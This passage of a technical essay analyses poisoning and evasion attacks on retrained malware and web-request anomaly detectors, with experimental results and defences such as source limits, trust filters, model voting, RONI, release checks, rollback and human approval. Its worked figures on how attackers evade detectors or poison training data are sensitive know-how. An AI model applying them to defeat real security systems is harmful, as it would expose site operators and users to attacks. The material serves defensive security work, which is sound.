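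Their attacker hid malware by adding up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. The malicious code stays in place, so the app should still do its damage. The strongest attacker had full knowledge of the current detector and at each step added the piece that lowered the malware score most. The researchers calculated how each piece would change the app's features instead of building and running every altered app.

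They compared three conditions:

- No attacker, with ordinary drift and monthly updates.
- An attacker who disguised malware against each month's current detector, while the disguised apps never entered retraining.
- An attacker who disguised all malware from January 2022 onwards, with the disguised apps replacing the originals in the pool from which the system chose apps to label.

The table shows results for the strongest attacker. Evasion is the share of malware that the detector caught before the disguise but missed afterwards. The F1 scores in the last column include the effect of evasion.

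| Detector | F1, no attacker | Evasion, no feedback | Evasion, with feedback | F1, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, a linear model | 30.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 38.3% | 100% | 79.6% | 7.5% |
| DeepDrebin, a neural network | 37.5% | 100% | 55.4% | 17.4% |
| DRMD, trained by reinforcement learning | 43.6% | 100% | 26.0% | 32.3% |
| DeepSets, a neural network that can read new features | 48.1% | 96.5% | 24.5% | 36.7% |
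| MalSets, whose score cannot fall when someone adds code | 38.4% | 0% | 0% | 38.4% |

Without feedback, monthly retraining did almost nothing to stop an attacker who adapted to each new version. The first five detectors changed every month for two and a half years, and the attacker still evaded them nearly every time. This result should be compared with that for the daily-retrained intrusion detectors, whose attacker never looked at the new version.

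Attackers did not always need up-to-date knowledge of the detector. An attacker who knew nothing about it and added harmless code at random evaded the detectors that lacked MalSets's kind of protection 62.3% of the time on average. Because this attack uses no knowledge of the detector, retraining cannot weaken it by making that knowledge outdated. Random changes to network traffic may work less well, and elShehaby and Matrawy warn that they can even make an attack easier to detect.

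Including the disguised apps in the retraining data helped most detectors, sometimes greatly. Of the malware DRMD would have caught without the disguise, the share it missed fell from all to about a quarter. The analysts had labeled the disguised apps correctly, so the attacker's own apps gave the detector examples of the disguise. The linear model learned nothing useful from these examples, so an operator cannot count on this benefit without testing for it.

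#### Hiding from the analysts

The researchers also tested a more careful attacker, who kept adding code until the detector was wrong and confident enough that the system was unlikely to select the app for labeling. DeepSets' evasion rate stayed at 24.5%, but its F1 was 30.3%, down from 36.7% when the attacker stopped as soon as it fooled the detector.

A short calculation helps explain the difference. If a detector has an F1 score of F and an attacker then hides a share a of the malware it catches, with everything else unchanged, the new score is

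F′ = (1 − a)F / (1 − aF/2).

With F = 0.481 and a = 0.245, F′ is about 0.386. When the attacker stopped early, the measured score of 36.7% was close to this, so evasion explains most of the loss. When the attacker also hid from the analysts, the measured score was about eight points lower than evasion would explain. The detector must have become worse, either by missing more undisguised malware or by flagging more harmless apps. The calculation is approximate because the figures average over many months, but the gap is large. Judged by evasion rate alone, the two attacks would have seemed equally harmful.

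Other detectors responded differently. DRMD did slightly better against the careful attacker, with an F1 of 34.1% and an evasion rate of 20.7%. The effect of hiding from analysts evidently depends on how a detector learns, so it should be tested in a separate run.

#### What the feedback run left out

MalSets had the same F1 score in every condition where it was measured, because adding code to an app can never lower the malware score MalSets gives it. The strongest attacker probably found no additions that would lower this score. If so, the apps used in retraining were the unaltered originals, and MalSets's unchanged F1 score under feedback adds little to the evidence from the tests without feedback.

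The attacker in this study wanted to get malware through, and any effect on retraining was incidental. Herzog and colleagues say that MalSets's design does not prevent poisoning, and suggest that someone could mislead it by adding malicious features to benign apps. In a poisoning test, the attacker would upload such apps for several months, and the apps would get whatever labels the update process assigns. The test would then measure how many harmless apps the detector blocks and how much malware it misses.

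### How one update schedule affects both attacks

Together, these experiments support Huang and colleagues' 2011 view that retraining can weaken evasion and enable poisoning in the same system. None measured both deliberate poisoning and stale evasion on the same detector, so the size of the trade-off remains unknown.

Suppose an evader needs two days to study a detector, and a poisoner needs three update rounds to change it enough. With weekly updates, the evader has up-to-date knowledge for about five days a week, and the poisoner needs three weeks. With daily updates, the evader's knowledge is always out of date, but the poisoner may need only three days. The three-day figure assumes that the poisoner can still supply the same share of the training data in each round and that a daily update changes the detector as much as a weekly one. The tester would have to check both assumptions.

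An attacker who has supplied part of the training data can predict some of the change in the detector's next version, and may be able to prepare a disguise against that version before it goes into use. The tester should therefore include an attacker who both poisons the training data and tries to evade the detector in the same run.

### A test for the web server

Before trusting the test results for the web server's detector, the tester can check the test program on simple cases where the centroid formulas give the right answer. With shuffled traffic, no drift and an attacker who steadily supplies 5% of the accepted requests, the average should settle about 0.053 radii from where it started. If the attacker instead sends 1,000 requests in a row, the average should move about 0.105 radii. A program that gives very different numbers probably has a mistake in its update rule or its simulated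 attacker.

The tester then restores the traffic to its real order and replays 60 days of it, under the limits in the server's threat model. Since the detector changes after every accepted request, the tester should try the exploits on a copy of it every few hundred requests, with and without padding. The tester now measures rounds to failure as the number of accepted requests before the first exploit gets through, and counts refused probes as well as accepted poisoning requests toward the attacker's effort.

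Recovery is especially important to test because the operator's emergency response may well keep the poison in place longer than a day of ordinary traffic would have. Once the attacker stops, the poisoned requests leave the window in about a day. But if the attack began ten days before the operator restores the seven-day-old copy, that copy may contain 500 poisoned requests, which will stay there until the updates resume.

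## Choosing safeguards for the update path

To keep poisoned requests out of the detector and its stored copies, an operator can add checks before training, during training, before a new version goes into use, and after it does. Most of these checks delay legitimate changes as well as attacks, so the operator has to decide how much delay the site can tolerate.

### Limits on sources and trust filters

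The simplest check limits how many training records may come from one source, such as an internet address. The site still answers requests above the limit but leaves them out of training. Attackers can get around the limit by using more addresses. In the *WAPP* tests, a limit of 30 records per address made no difference, and the system leaves it off by default. The training set held only 116 poisoned records, so the limit may have had few records to exclude. The system also waits for at least 50 different addresses and 12 hours of traffic before it writes a rule. The paper's adaptive attacker met both conditions by sending traffic from 60 addresses over more than 12 hours.

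A trust filter combines several such signals. *WAPP* uses seven. For example, it drops requests that an existing firewall flagged and learns only from requests the site answered successfully. The most effective signal in its tests was a frequency floor, which allows a special character in a field only if at least 90% of the observed values contain it.

The main test used 1,080 clean records and the 116 poisoned ones. Without a filter, the learned rules let through 35% of attack requests, and 8 of the 11 rules accepted at least one. With a filter using all seven signals, they let through 9%, and one rule in nine accepted an attack. The paper combines the two rates into a resilience score, which rose from 53% to 90%. An older method of profiling web requests scored 62%. Removing the frequency floor lowered the score to 77%, and removing any other single signal did not lower it.

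The floor works because it forces the attacker to send many poisoned values. If no ordinary value contains a character, the attacker has to send nine poisoned values for every ordinary one to reach 90%. The adaptive attacker never got above 50%.

The same strictness blocks ordinary users. With its default settings, the filter kept out the poison but blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames in one test and all 15 legitimate comments in another. Commas appear in about half of people's comments, far below the floor. In a separate test, the rule blocked 28 of 43 legitimate usernames with a floor of 90% and none with a floor of 10%, and it stopped all 13 attacks at both settings. But at 10%, one poisoned value for every nine ordinary ones is enough to get a new character allowed, and the paper did not test poisoning at that setting.

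### Voting among models trained on different hours

An attack that lasts a few hours contaminates only a few hours of data. In 2008, researchers at Columbia University used this to clean training data. They cut the traffic into slices of about three hours, trained a small model on each slice, and had all the models vote on every packet. They removed each packet that more than a set share of the models labeled abnormal, then trained the final detector on the rest.

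A year later, *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, by Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues, automated the choice of settings. Their program ends a slice once new byte sequences have become rare. To choose V, it takes the packets that at least one model labels abnormal and calculates p(V), the share of them that a threshold of V would keep. It then picks the V that makes p(V) − V largest. For example, if a threshold of 0.3 keeps 80% of these packets and a threshold of 0.5 keeps 85%, the differences are 0.5 and 0.35, so the program picks 0.3.

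On one university web server, a detector trained on uncleaned traffic caught none of the test attacks because its training data contained the same kind of attack. After cleaning with hand-picked settings, it caught all of them, and its false positive rate rose from 0.07% to 0.10%. With automatic settings, it caught 92.9%, with a false positive rate of 0.16%. All the attacks targeted one forum program, so these detection rates may not carry over to other attacks.

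Voting fails against an attacker who keeps contaminating the training data for long enough. For this server the program set V to 0.35, so a packet stays in the training data if at least 65% of the models classify it as normal. The updating version uses the latest 25 models, which cover about 75 hours. With equal weights, the attacker has to contaminate 17 of them, which takes about 51 hours. When the Columbia group put the same attack packet into every slice, the detection rate fell from 100% to 29%.

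Traffic to a new page on the site takes just as long to be accepted, because models trained before the page existed vote against it. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a legitimate change from an attack that slowly pollutes most of the models. The delay may still be worthwhile, because on traffic from several months later, a detector that never updated raised alerts on about 7% of packets, while the updating version returned to less than 1%. Each update took about six minutes on a computer of the time.

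In *Online Training and Sanitization of AD Systems*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues proposed that sites exchange models of the traffic they had rejected. An attack would then have to resemble normal traffic at all of them. The exchange helps only if another site has recognised the attack.

### Rejecting samples that do harm

Nelson and colleagues designed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a defence for spam filters. The defender trains one filter on a small set of emails and a second filter on the same set plus one new email. If the second filter makes many more errors than the first on test emails with known labels, the defender discards the new email.

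The Berkeley group's experiments used only 20 training emails and 50 test emails, so one added email makes up nearly 5% of the training data and its effect is easy to measure. RONI rejected every dictionary-attack email the group tried. But when it removed some of the 1,000 emails used to train a filter, the share of legitimate mail classified correctly fell from 98% to 95%, while the share of spam classified correctly rose from 80% to 87%. The filter therefore misclassified more than twice as much legitimate mail.

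RONI suits dictionary attacks because each attack email does a lot of damage. A poisoned request to the web server, however, moves the centre by only about 0.0001 radii, which would rarely change a decision on any test set. The operator could instead test a whole day's requests from one group of addresses together, but an attacker can spread the requests over several groups and days. RONI also misses harm to decisions about events that the test set doesn't include, such as a competitor's bid that nobody has sent yet. Checking 10,000 records one by one is slow because it takes 10,000 training runs.

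The test set also goes out of date. If a company starts running its own login scripts, training on correctly labeled examples of them would cause errors on the old test set, so RONI would reject the data the detector needs.

### Training that resists extreme data

Robust estimators limit the influence of extreme values, as ANTIDOTE did for the backbone detector. The web server could do the same by using a median instead of an average. If ordinary requests were normally distributed along the direction of the exploit, with a standard deviation of 0.1 radii, an attacker with a steady 5% share could move the average by 0.053 radii but the median by only about 0.007.

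A median also reduces the influence of legitimate minorities. If requests for a new search page make up 30% of traffic and lie 0.5 radii from the old traffic, the average moves 0.15 radii towards them and the median about 0.06. Taking a separate median for each of the server's features would also discard nearly all the information the detector uses, because most three-byte runs occur in fewer than half of all requests and so have a median count of zero. The operator would need a median of whole requests, such as the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

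Forgetting old traffic more slowly gives the other checks more time, but it delays the detector's adaptation to legitimate changes just as much. For averages and linear classifiers, the operator can use the 2025 certificate to find out what is guaranteed at a given learning rate.

### Deciding whether to release a candidate

*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) studies the decision to replace a detector with a newly trained candidate. Its basic check releases the candidate if the candidate's balanced accuracy on 32 labeled flows, half of them attacks, is at least as high as the current version's. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on benign traffic and its accuracy on attacks. A strict variant also rejects ties.

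Checking candidates before release helped when they had less training data than the current version. In one test without drift, the current version had learned from 2,000 examples of each class and the candidates from 512. Releasing every candidate lowered balanced accuracy by 1.7 points compared with never updating, and the strict check cut that loss to 0.03 points. When the candidates also had 2,000 examples of each class, neither check had a clear benefit on average.

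When the current version had already failed, more cautious release checks reduced the accuracy gained from updating. In one replay of traffic in its original order, the old detector's balanced accuracy had fallen to 51.8%. Releasing every candidate added 35.3 points, and the strict check added 28.8. A statistical test that required firmer evidence added only 0.9 because it approved almost no candidates.

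Releasing every candidate did at least as well as never updating in all 13 of the replays that Fernández-Barrios and colleagues ran in time order. This result is not evidence about poisoning, because the researchers assume that nobody manipulates the training data, the drift alarms or the labeled flows. They also do not present their checks as defences against poisoning.

A check on 32 flows would probably miss a narrow attack. If a poisoned candidate accepts one kind of exploit that makes up 1% of attacks, a random sample of 16 attacks has about a 15% chance of including it. The operator should therefore keep a list of exploits that every candidate must reject.

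The size of a drift alarm was also a poor guide to whether an update would help. Across 250 alarms, it had almost no correlation with the candidate's later advantage. The current version's recent accuracy was a much better guide. The lower that accuracy was, the more the candidate tended to help, with correlations of about −0.7.

#### Waiting, and stopping when false alarms rise

Before release, an operator can run the candidate beside the current version without enforcing its decisions. *WAPP* tests new rules this way, on legitimate inputs that it did not use for training. The test is necessary because the system's own confidence score mostly reflects how much traffic supports a rule, and the username rule that blocked 28 of 43 legitimate names had a high score. Waiting a few days also gives the operator time to learn about a new attack from other sources and remove it from the data, but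 it delays the detector's response to real changes in traffic.

Stopping updates when false alarms rise suits the web server's detector, which accepts traffic within a ball of fixed size. This safeguard can fail completely if a detector can accept more traffic without rejecting any it accepted before. In a pilot test for *WAPP*, poisoning about 1% of the training data let nine of ten attacks through while the false positive rate stayed at zero.

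Outsiders can also trigger such a stop on purpose. Suppose the web server stops updating after refusing 0.5% of a day's 10,000 requests. Ordinary visitors account for about 10 refusals, so 41 obvious exploits would be enough. The stop should therefore keep the current version in place and alert a person, because restoring an old version automatically would let outsiders choose when the detector reverts.

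### Comparing with a fixed reference

If each candidate is compared only with the version it would replace, small losses can add up. Suppose a weekly candidate passes as long as its miss rate is no more than 0.5 percentage points above the previous version's. After 20 weeks, the miss rate could be 10 points higher than at the start, even though every candidate passed. The operator also needs to compare each candidate with a fixed, older version.

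Fixed references go out of date at different speeds. An old exploit remains a useful test as long as the server runs software with that weakness, but a sample of benign traffic may be useless after a redesign. Even fairly recent data can be a problem. In the time-ordered replays by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, the check used labeled flows that were several periods old, and the researchers suspect that the age of the data explains part of the loss the checks caused. The operator can therefore keep the exploit list for years but has to renew the benign sample, and an attacker active during a renewal may get poisoned requests into the new reference.

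### Rollback and tracing

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues recommend keeping earlier versions of the detector so that the operator can restore one, although they did not test this. The archive has to reach back further than the longest attack the operator might overlook, and it should contain each version's threshold and training data as well as the model. For the web server, a year of daily windows takes only about 7 gigabytes at two kilobytes per request, but the operator then has to protect a year of visitors' requests.

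Restoring an old model does not remove the poison from the stored data, and the next retraining would bring it back. The operator first has to find out which data caused the change. For the web server, this is simple arithmetic. If c_ref is the centre of a clean older version, each request x in the window contributes

(x − c_ref) · a / (n · r)

to the displacement towards an exploit in direction a. The operator can add up these contributions for each address and see which addresses moved the centre most. Poisoned requests also affected which later requests the detector accepted, so the operator should restore the clean version, leave out the suspect addresses and replay all the updates since then. A month of traffic is only 300,000 requests.

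Neural networks have no such formula, but the operator can retrain without a group of suspect sources and see whether the problem disappears. If one source out of 1,000 is responsible, repeatedly halving the group finds it in about ten training runs. This may not work if many sources each contributed a little, because removing half of them may only weaken the effect.

A rollback also undoes legitimate changes, and disguises that worked against the old version will work again.

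### A configuration for the web server

Suppose the operator now releases a new version once a day and requires each version's centre to stay within 0.05 radii of a reference centre. The nearest of Kloft and Laskov's 20 exploits lay 0.058 radii outside the ball, so this limit would keep all 20 out.

If the average of ordinary requests moves by at most μ radii, the earlier limit on the centre's displacement D becomes

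D ≤ μ + ν/(1 − ν).

It holds for any timing, including the midnight burst, if ν is the largest share of any window that the attacker can supply.

The operator allows 0.02 radii for ordinary drift. If the detector rejects up to 0.5% of ordinary requests, the average of the rest can shift by about another 0.005 radii, so μ, the total allowance for ordinary traffic, is 0.025. That leaves 0.025 for the attacker, so ν, the attacker's share of requests, can be at most 2.4%, or about 240 of the 10,000 requests. If the operator assumes that an attacker controls up to 20 addresses, each address may contribute at most 12 requests to a window.

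| Safeguard | Setting | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source limit | 12 requests per address in any window | Busy addresses count for less, and the window needs at least 834 addresses to fill |
| Waiting period | Three days before a request enters training | The detector adapts to new pages three days later |
| Distance check | Centre within 0.05 radii of the reference | Larger changes wait for a person |
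| Exploit list | Candidate must refuse every entry | Staff have to keep adding new exploits |
| False alarm stop | No updates after a day with more than 0.5% refusals | Outsiders can trigger it |
| Archive | One year of versions and training data | Storage and privacy |

The weakest assumption is the number of addresses an attacker controls. An attacker with 1,000 addresses could send one request from each, supply 10% of the window and move the centre by up to 0.11 radii. The distance check would block that release and keep the exploits out, but the detector would also stop adapting until someone found the cause. Counting whole networks instead of single addresses makes this attack harder but disadvantages visitors who share a network.

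Renewing the reference can preserve movement caused by poisoning. Suppose the site's owners redesign it, and the operator adopts the new centre as the reference. If poisoning caused 0.025 radii of the movement, the attacker keeps that gain and can start again. After three such renewals the total is 0.075 radii, more than the distance to the nearest exploit. At each renewal, the operator should measure how far every listed exploit lies from the new ball and set the movement limit below the smallest distance. If an exploit already falls inside the ball, no limit on movement will help, and the operator has to shrink the radius or write a rule for that exploit.

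### Human approval and its cost

None of these checks can distinguish a site redesign from a patient attacker by traffic alone, but a person can ask the web team whether they launched a search page last week. *WAPP* also leaves the final decision to enforce a rule to an operator.

The approver should look for the reason the centre moved rather than judge whether each request is harmless, because poisoned requests can be harmless in themselves. For the web server, the approver could see the addresses that contributed most to the movement, a sample of 50 requests from those addresses and a list of recent changes to the site. At 20 seconds per request, reading the sample would take about 17 minutes, compared with 56 hours for all 10,000 requests in a day's traffic.

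Collecting labeled attacks for a release check takes more work. If 1% of flows are attacks, someone has to inspect about 1,600 flows to find 16, which takes nearly nine hours at the same speed. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues estimated in a simulation that starting with flows that triggered alerts would reduce this work by a factor of five to eight.

Cretu and colleagues proposed automating some of the checking with a "shadow sensor", a closely monitored copy of the application that runs suspicious requests and detects whether they do damage. One such copy ran 44 times slower than the original, but if 0.1% of requests went to it, the average response time would rise by about 4%. The sensor can sort real attacks from false alarms, but it cannot replace the approver, because a request can poison the training data without damaging the copy.

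How often the approver has to review the reference depends on how quickly ordinary traffic at the site uses up its allowance of 0.02 radii. If that takes a month, there are about 12 reviews a year, which take a few hours in total. If it takes a day, the reviews take about 100 hours a year, and an approver who nearly always says yes may stop reading the requests. The operator could reduce the number of reviews by allowing more drift, but there is little room to do so because some exploits are as close as 0.058 radii.
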